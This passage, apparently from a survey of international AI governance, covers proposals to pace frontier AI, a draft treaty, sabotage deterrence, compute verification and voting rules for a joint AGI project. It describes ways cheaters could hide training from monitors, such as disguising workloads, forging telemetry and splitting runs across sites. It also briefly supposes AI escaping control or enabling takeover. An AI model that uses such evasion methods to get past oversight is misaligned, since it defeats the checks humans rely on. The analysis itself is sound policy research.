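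Another option is to let development continue until a test gives a worrying result. The MIRI draft includes this as an extra safeguard by letting officials pause a monitored training run if the model shows alarming abilities or behaviour. On its own, the rule would barely restrict development while models remained harmless. Scher and colleagues think this approach would be too risky because tests may come too late. Once a test finds a dangerous ability, the model already exists, and somebody has to keep it from being stolen or misused. Rivals would also have to agree in advance on the tests, who runs them and what would end the pause.

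*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not propose any limit yet. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. Despite the headline, the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later.

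That modest request helped to attract support, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The request also left large disagreements unresolved. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed the letter because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

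Amodei wants to start slowing down now. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposes that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law prevents companies from cooperating. Democracies would then seek whatever agreement they can reach with authoritarian states. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability.

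In November, Amodei (2026) added an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that even the safety standard Anthropic hopes to bring the industry up to is "woefully inadequate".

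Others want to ban superintelligence outright. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. A ban has a clearer goal than pacing, but inspectors would still need to know which training runs to stop, so it would need limits much like those in the MIRI draft.

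### Do limits favour whoever is ahead?

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation has some basis. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting Chinese access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

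The MIRI draft would treat the United States and China more equally. Both would face the same training limits, and the draft lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. China could normally buy AI chips from other members, a real gain over today's export controls. But the United States could still veto sales of chipmaking machines to China, and the ban on research into better chips would make it hard for China to catch up by itself. Countries outside the Council would have more reason to object, because the two Council members could amend the treaty without them.

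### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a way for states to restrain their rivals without an agreement. It is called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those fail, bomb the data centre. A state that expects this has little to gain by trying. The paper argued that sabotage is easy enough that states already deter each other this way. To limit the risk of escalation, it recommended that states make their likely responses clear and build data centres far from cities.

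In the race model, a penalty could stop the trailing team from breaking its safety promise, and the threat of sabotage could be that penalty. But a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, so it must know how close the rival is. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in 2025 that AI progress is much harder to see than a missile launch, and that sabotage might only delay a determined state. It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A government may start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acts too early, or face a superintelligence if it waits too long.

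Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without perfect information. They argued that large AI projects are difficult to hide from spies, and that nuclear deterrence held despite considerable uncertainty about which actions would provoke retaliation. This argument is stronger for data centres than for software. Satellites can photograph a building but cannot show whether the AI inside has begun to design its successor. Fear of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their projects, which would make the scheme less stable over time.

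The MIRI draft relies on the same threat, since its Protective Actions are a form of sabotage. Scher and colleagues put the threat in writing because they think it deters better when everyone understands it. The treaty would also set an explicit limit, give states a way to show they have not crossed it, and specify when an attack must end.

### What the easier designs give up

| Design | What it forbids | What sets it off | What rivals must accept |
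|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage deterrence | A bid for dominance through AI | A rival decides that the bid has begun | Spying and the danger of attack |
| Banned uses | Named uses, such as attacks on power grids | Always in force | A public promise |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | A later decision to slow down | Joint work on the tools |
| Amodei's plan | Progress that outruns safety work | Limits still to be agreed | Evaluators inside companies, then checks between states |
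| Pause after tests | Further training of a worrying model | A test result | Common tests and access to models |
| MIRI draft | Large training runs and research that would get around the limits | Always in force above fixed limits | Foreign inspectors, chip registers and limits on research |

Sabotage deterrence requires the least trust, because rivals do not have to agree on anything. But it does not protect them from a project they fail to notice, and a mistaken attack could start a war. A list of banned uses is the least demanding of the actual agreements, since a government can sign it without letting anyone inspect its laboratories. But it does not address the risk of AI escaping control during development, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues want a treaty.

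A pause after tests would address some of that danger if the tests find it in time. Amodei's plan would give researchers more time, but a year or two may be too little if alignment is very hard. Fixed limits on training and research don't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous model. But they are the hardest for distrustful rivals to accept, because each would have to open its most valuable laboratories to the other.

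Governments could begin by banning certain uses of AI and add stricter limits as trust grows, which is how Scher and colleagues imagine the treaty coming about. But AI may improve faster than trust grows. With each year of delay, more chips spread around the world and smaller training runs become more powerful, so governments may eventually have to accept stricter limits than those they first refused.

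## How could countries check that others are keeping the agreement?

A government that stops its own large training runs needs to know whether its rivals have stopped theirs. It can find out only if cheating leaves traces, and some kinds of AI development leave far more than others. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them, megawatts of electricity and a large staff. But a researcher can test a better training method on a few chips and carry the code away on a memory stick.

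*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners claim, and that nobody has undeclared chips, whether in a secret data centre or scattered across many sites. The second task is harder, because failing to find undeclared chips doesn't prove that there are none.

### Finding the chips

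Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret buildings. Because few companies make advanced AI chips, inspectors could count the chips at the source, follow them to declared data centres and install cameras to check that they stay there.

Tracking works less well for chips that left the factory before the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. A chip's owner may also not be its user, since customers can rent computing power from abroad. In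 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times).

Satellites and electricity records can help find missing chips if enough of them are in one place. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software for finding data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could belong to a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are ambiguous too, because paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power around the clock.

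Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with 10,000 or more chips if nobody hid them, but could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the MIRI draft requires owners to register anything above 16 H100s, a threshold over 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably reveal. Enforcing it would depend mostly on chip tracking and informants.

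### Checking what known chips do

Inspectors could start as soon as a government let them in. They can count chips and compare the total with the register, but they cannot tell what the chips are computing by looking at them. If doubts remain, they can insist that the owner switch the chips off, and then check that the chips stay off. But a government can refuse inspectors entry, or delay them at the gate while staff remove the evidence.

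Inspectors could audit the computing itself, much as accountants audit a company. The owner logs every job and saves intermediate versions of each model. Inspectors rerun parts of the log and compare the results. If the results match and the log covers nearly all the hours the chips were available, the owner had too little capacity left for a banned run. The owner might still cheat by writing code that passes the rerun while doing something else. Both sides would also have to trust the computers that do the rerunning, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

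Chips could also report on themselves. A chip would prove its location by answering coded messages from servers at known sites. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. But anyone who extracts the secret key that signs the chip's answers can send signed answers from somewhere else. Buyers may also distrust the manufacturer. China, for example, would have reason to fear that an American chip with a built-in reporting system was revealing more than the treaty required.

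Devices beside the chips avoid some of these problems, because both governments could examine them before attaching them to chips already in use. Some would copy the data passing between chips so inspectors could compare it with the declared job. Others would limit the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little for the constant exchange of data that large training runs need.

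### What a power meter can reveal

Researchers tested power meters, one of the simplest devices for checking compliance, in several ways in 2026. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

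The researchers then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixes small updates to the model with ordinary use, 48% to 88% of the time, until an extra rule raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so anyone cheating would need more chips or more time. These results are encouraging, but they come from one chip, and inspectors would need access to the building to install the probe.

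Chips already have counters for power and temperature, which would be cheaper to use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested them on 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp report that this method caught the hardest disguise only about 43% of the time, and that an operator who controls the software could forge the readings.

Inspectors also need to know how much hidden computing a meter can rule out. The energy that one operation takes depends on the data, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Suppose inspectors know only that a declared operation takes between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. An operator who gets it down to 1 unit can use the other half unit for hidden operations. If those also take 1 unit each, the operator can hide one for every two declared.

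In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derived the general formula and applied it to measurements of Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, when inspectors could also rerun the declared work in the conditions they had observed.

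Whether 5.9% is small enough depends on the treaty's limit. In a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, 5.9% of the capacity could reach 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's upper limit, in about 20 days. Reaching 10^26 would take more than five years, so the same checks could support a high limit but not a low one.

Power meters can also raise false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes five electrical loads that were not AI training, including an ordinary computing task whose power use had a similar rhythm, and all five scored as training. A suspicious reading is therefore enough to justify sending inspectors, but far from enough to justify bombing a data centre.

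### People who talk

Banned research on algorithms may leave no physical trace, but the people who do it can reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. These methods can fail if staff are loyal, frightened or good at lying. They will also weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because exposure is less likely when fewer people are involved.

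*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion. Satellites and spies need little or none, inspectors need permission, and devices on chips need rules about the hardware.

| Method | What it can reveal | How it can fail | Usable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips missing from the register | Old stocks, smuggling, rented chips | Partly; full tracking needs access to factories |
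| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites | Yes, above about 10 MW |
| Inspectors | Undeclared chips at a known site | Refusal or delay | Yes, with permission |
| Rerunning declared work | False logs | Code written to pass the check | No; needs computers both sides trust |
| Devices on chips | A chip's location and activity | Stolen keys, distrust of the manufacturer | Not securely enough against a state |
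| Devices beside chips | Disguised training | New disguises, false alarms | In trials only |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Loyal or frightened staff | Yes |

### How long would a cheat need?

Suppose a government secretly runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of capacity. Together they perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18, operations a second. If the forbidden capability needs a training run of 10^26 operations, the run takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, so the breakout time is about 289 days.

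Suppose also that inspectors have three independent methods, each with a 10% chance per month of exposing the project. These rates are assumed, since nobody has measured them. The chance that all three methods miss the project is 0.9^3, or about 73%, in a given month and about 5% over the full 289 days, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching it. The MIRI draft estimates that better algorithms could cut the computing needed to a third within a year. The run would then finish in 96 days, and the chance of detection would fall to about 63%.

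| Case | Time available for detection | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 289 days | 95% |
| Better algorithms cut the computing to a third | 96 days | 63% |
| As above, but the three methods always fail together | 96 days | 28% |
| Better algorithms, but the cheat first spends four months building the site | 218 days | 90% |
| Original algorithms, but the forbidden run is only 10^24 operations | 3 days | 3% |

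The four months of building are realistic because, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A government that had hidden a finished site before signing would skip this stage. With a limit as low as 10^24, inspectors have almost no chance of catching the run in progress, so they have to find the chips before it starts.

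Catching a cheat is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a follower who cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later it needs less than six, because it has far more chips to cheat with. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth making.

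These dates depend on values Gan assumed for the illustration, but the mechanism is plausible. Growth in computing power shortens the response time, so a cap on chip production, which the MIRI draft allows, should help an agreement last longer.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience checking that countries keep nuclear agreements. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one as possible models for AI. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. Inspectors also plan their visits around breakout time. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use in a bomb, the agency aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within about a month.

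The International Atomic Energy Agency's worst failure came from inspecting only the sites that countries declared. In the 1980s, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings at a site they had been visiting. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, though only in countries that accept it. If inspectors audited only declared data centres, they could miss secret AI development in the same way.

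The comparison between nuclear and AI inspections fails in several ways. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Plutonium also leaves particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth, whereas a finished AI model is a file that somebody can copy and hide. And the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to allow inspections in the two most powerful states.

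The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent for that last problem, although missiles are much easier to count than computations. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases and posted a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that new ways to verify missiles helped to make the treaty possible.

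### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped create the treaty, yet it secretly expanded its own weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it, many in supposedly civilian institutes.

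In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Ten years later, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992. Pasechnik's account was much harder for the Soviet government to explain away than the deaths had been.

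Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and company secrets at risk. AI companies could raise the same objections to inspections of their work.

Large-scale AI training is currently easier to police than biology because a frontier training run needs rare chips and a great deal of power, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample with equipment that vaccine makers also use. Research on algorithms is already hard to police in the same way as biology, and training will become so as it needs less computing power.

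### Inspecting without stealing

Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also let an inspector copy a rival's best AI model. A full list of data centres would help a rival choose targets for sabotage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that an ideal check would show each side that the other is following the rules without revealing either side's most important secrets. Gan's model leaves out the harm from losing secrets, so real governments may give up on an agreement sooner than it predicts.

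Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre whose hardware and software both governments have examined. Its computers would run the agreed checks on confidential logs and release only the verdict. One side might still tamper with the hardware, so the host could supply a batch of identical devices, and the inspectors could choose at random which to install and which to take apart.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions, including fast progress in algorithms and efficient training across many sites. It makes the technical work worth starting before there is any treaty. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect verification to let the two countries cooperate on a wider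 range of AI risks.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could avoid large data centres by linking many small ones. Newer training methods make this easier because the sites need to exchange data less often. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to show that such a network could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit even if every site were too small to need registration. The simulation goes well beyond anything demonstrated so far, since the largest published run with the main method used less than half the computing the draft allows. But the trend is worrying, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes seriously the sceptical view that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

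The best reply is that scattered training wastes computing power and so needs more chips in total, which makes a good chip register harder to evade. Rahman recommends registering groups of chips by their memory as well as their speed, and combining the register with surprise inspections, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that limits on chip exports also remain useful.

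More sites also give investigators more chances to find one. If each of 100 sites had an independent 1% chance of being exposed each month, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was exposed in a given month. Investigators would still have to prove that the site belonged to a larger network, and a single rack of chips might not be enough evidence.

### When training is no longer the main event

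Limits on training matter less if developers can get better results by letting a finished model work for longer, or can use thousands of copies of it to do AI research. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of a training run making many attempts at a task between updates.

To monitor how a model is used, inspectors would have to know where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the model's files inside one data centre, which inspectors would then watch closely. This could work for a company's most advanced systems, but not for models the public has already downloaded.

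Military use is even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, because armies will not let rivals examine their weapons in detail. Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

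## Could several countries build and govern advanced AI together?

Governments that cannot fully inspect one another's AI laboratories could run one together instead. Supporters of such a joint project want it to end the race between its members and prevent any one company or state from controlling superintelligence. It would not stop countries outside the project from racing or from gaining that control themselves, so somebody would still have to look for secret projects elsewhere.

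Most of the work in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is unfinished, and the researchers do not plan to take it further. But the series includes exact voting shares and a draft treaty, so it is easier to test than most proposals of this kind.

### How a research project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever first builds AGI might end up governing the world without having planned to. If developers know how to align an AGI, they have to decide what rules it will follow. The obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to make the final decision whenever the rules are unclear or somebody wants to change them. The board therefore controls the AGI and every later system the project builds. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the board has a decisive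 strategic advantage unless somebody stops it quickly.

Forethought speculates that such a board might, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, stop anyone else from building superintelligence and claim the resources of space. The board could also hand power back, such as by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

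None of this is inevitable. Progress may hit bottlenecks, competitors may catch up and existing governments may cope. The outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how far one project can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought argues only that nobody can rule out the extreme case.

Of the possible owners of advanced AI, a company is the least likely to rule the world, because its government is stronger and can watch it or take it over. A national project has no government above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they received a copy of the model. These threats would work less well against a consortium of countries, which would have more military power and fewer adversaries, and might contain the whole chip supply chain. A joint project is therefore the hardest for outsiders to restrain, which makes its internal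 rules especially important.

### What Forethought would build into the project

Forethought would put governments in charge rather than a company. Corporate boards were not designed to govern political power, and a chief executive could outwit the board, or ignore it once the AGI worked. Forethought also expects a government to take over a successful private project anyway, hastily and without its allies.

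Several governments are safer than one because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. A footnote in the LessWrong version, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, illustrates this with a simple model. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and n of them would have to agree, the chance of an autocracy is 0.2^n, which is 20% with one leader and 0.16% with four.

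More controversially, Forethought would admit only democracies to the governing coalition. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, so insisting on one might lead the country to go ahead alone. Forethought also thinks the moral gain from global membership may be fairly small. Moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Most of the beings affected, including future people, animals and possible digital minds, would have no vote in either case. These ratios make it easy to overlook the more than seven billion living people whom the smaller coalition would leave out.

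The arrangement would be temporary, because people should be able to design a better one later with AGI's help. Votes would be weighted, because under one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The weights would also be fixed, because if they followed population, a country might outvote everyone else after AGI by creating digital citizens or raising children with artificial wombs and robots. Forethought admits that fixed weights could eventually become very unfair to countries whose populations grow for ordinary reasons. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty.

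Forethought holds all these views weakly. It claims only that the prospect of a world government makes each feature more desirable, and other considerations could outweigh this. For example, a government-led project might concentrate power further, because governments face fewer checks than companies, and it might be less competent than today's laboratories at keeping AI under control.

### Would more members mean more authoritarians?

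Forethought cites a survey as its last argument for limiting membership. Across the countries surveyed, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in eight likely members of an AGI project: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

Forethought's 64% is about twice the median in the original results. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31% across 24 countries, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Forethought probably weighted its average by population, so India counts for a great deal. That is the right figure for a world body with one vote per person, but the median is a better guide to one where every country has an equal vote. Pew also asked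 people what would improve their democracy, and the share who suggested replacing it reached 1% in only three countries.

People who would accept a strong leader at home may still want a democratic body above the national level. Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries for *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* International majorities rejected a world government only when the question did not specify its form and the researchers counted every country equally. *New Oxford/Dublin research*, published on EJIL: Talk!, reports overwhelming majorities in various countries for a democratic world government that deals with global problems such as climate change.

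Governments would sit on the project's board, and some of them do not answer to their own people. This is a stronger reason to worry about admitting dictatorships than any of the poll results.

### A precedent in orbit

Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from creating a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries. The plan moved quickly, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements two years later. The network reached every continent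 in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The interim agreements based votes on expected use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5%, so it could block any decision. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so their support was then enough for the United States to overcome European opposition. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

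Members paid for the system, earned a return on their investment and had free access to its inventions and technical data. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network and hired other firms to build the satellites. The United States accepted that it would have to renegotiate, and under the definitive agreements of 1973 its share could not exceed 40%, however much it used the system. Intelsat gradually took over management from COMSAT.

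The founding convention of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, gives every member state one vote and requires the laboratory to publish its results and stay out of military work. Publication makes sense for particle physics, but publishing an AGI could give terrorists access to it. Bostrom sees two more problems with a "CERN for AGI": staff from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make theft hard to prevent, and the project might be too slow to compete with companies. He grants that it could be fairer than a national project and easier for rival great powers to accept.

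### Shares instead of seats

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which private companies develop AGI and their ownership is spread across the world. Individuals, pension funds and governments, including America's rivals, could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. The model's main attraction is that it relies on property law, which already exists and which people understand. Influential shareholders would also have a personal reason to resist nationalisation. Bostrom calls the present situation an imperfect version of the model, and says he offers the model for comparison rather than out of very strong conviction.

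He also claims that it would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. A national project scores 0.96 even if every American has an equal stake, while the world's share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and people too poor to buy shares would depend on governments or charities to do it for them.

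Control could be far more concentrated than ownership. Bostrom's illustration includes shares with one vote, ten votes and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one vote, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute the votes widely too, but the founders of AI companies have obvious reasons to disagree.

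| Model | Who owns it | Who votes | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, interim (1964) | Members, by expected use | US 60.1%, but needs partners for important decisions | Members get service and technical data |
| Intelsat, definitive (1973) | Members, by use | US at most 40% on the main board; one vote per country in an assembly | Members; any state in the UN's telecommunications union may join |
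| CERN | Member states | One vote per state | Everyone, through publication |
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Countries and private investors | US 52%; only countries vote | Members and approved outsiders can buy access to the AI |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Depends on the class of share | Customers, within the host government's rules |

### How a voting rule can cancel a vote

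A member's share of weighted votes may be a poor measure of its influence. For example, if three members hold 52, 28 and 20 of the 100 votes and decisions require a simple majority, the largest member decides every vote and the other two cannot change the outcome.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision | What the smallest member can do |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | The largest member alone | Nothing |
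| Two-thirds | The largest with either partner, on 80 or 72 votes | Supply the missing votes |
| 75 | The largest and the middle member together, on 80 votes | Nothing |
| More than 80 | All three together | Block anything |

Under the two-thirds rule, the member with 20 votes has as much influence as the member with 28, because the largest member needs the support of only one of them and either is enough. Raising the requirement to 75 votes would leave the smallest member with no influence, although it might seem to protect small members better. The largest and smallest members could no longer reach the threshold together, so the smallest member's votes would never affect the outcome. Under either rule, the largest member can block any decision, because the other two have only 48 votes between them.

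Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies could not vote.

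Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The vote requirement might not constrain the United States, which would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted. The founders' consent is therefore the main safeguard, because the United States would need five of the other eight founders to agree.

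### Could the project become what it was meant to prevent?

A joint project might create the all-powerful authority its members feared. In Forethought's own model of its voting plan, the risk of autocracy falls to 0.16% only if four leaders have to agree. For ordinary decisions, which the American president could settle alone, the risk stays at 20%. Leaders are also not independent of one another, since the same economic crisis or political movement can bring similar people to power in several democracies.

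Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and all the founding governments would have access to switches that shut the centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought also wants the AI's rules to prevent loyalty to any single country or person.

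Bostrom suggests that the data centres run only while enough countries keep sending them a coded message. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for example, the machines would stop only if six countries withheld theirs. This would prevent one government from halting the project over an unrelated quarrel, as it could if each founder had its own off switch.

These devices would work best against a government that did not yet have a working superintelligence. Once it had one, it might send soldiers into the data centres on its territory and use the AI to disable the switches. Splitting the weights also offers little protection while the model is running, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them.

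The time limit has a similar weakness. Under the draft treaty, members would replace the interim arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat shows that a dominant country can keep a promise to give up votes. But the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and Forethought concedes that the country might be less willing to make the same bargain if its lead in AI were likely to grow. If nobody could remove the board, it could break the promise, just as Goertzel's AI Nanny could.

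One reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* objected that any government with an AGI ends in rule by AI, because even humans who controlled the AGI could soon make themselves more than human. The reader thought people would stay in charge only if the AGI gave governments a way to prevent another AGI and then deleted itself. That goes too far if people can still switch the AI off, but it is a reasonable warning that good voting rules don't make an AI obey.

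### One Western project or several?

A joint project would probably replace several competing laboratories with one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that this would be unwise.

Merging the laboratories would reduce racing between them. The gain might be modest, though, because regulation could also slow a race and competition sometimes improves safety. Rival companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to win customers who want reliable products. Teams within a single project might also still race one another.

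The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the West's lead and leave more time to pause later. Forethought wants the joint project to fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and accepts that AGI would arrive earlier as a result. But bureaucracy could slow the project, and China could respond by merging its own laboratories. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to stop development at the crucial moment.

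It is also unclear whether merging projects would reduce the risk of theft. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a much more valuable target. If each of five laboratories had an independent 10% chance of losing its model, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was stolen. A merged project would be safer by this measure if its own risk were below 41%. Its risk might be higher than that if a rival state concentrated all its resources on the one target and attacked earlier.

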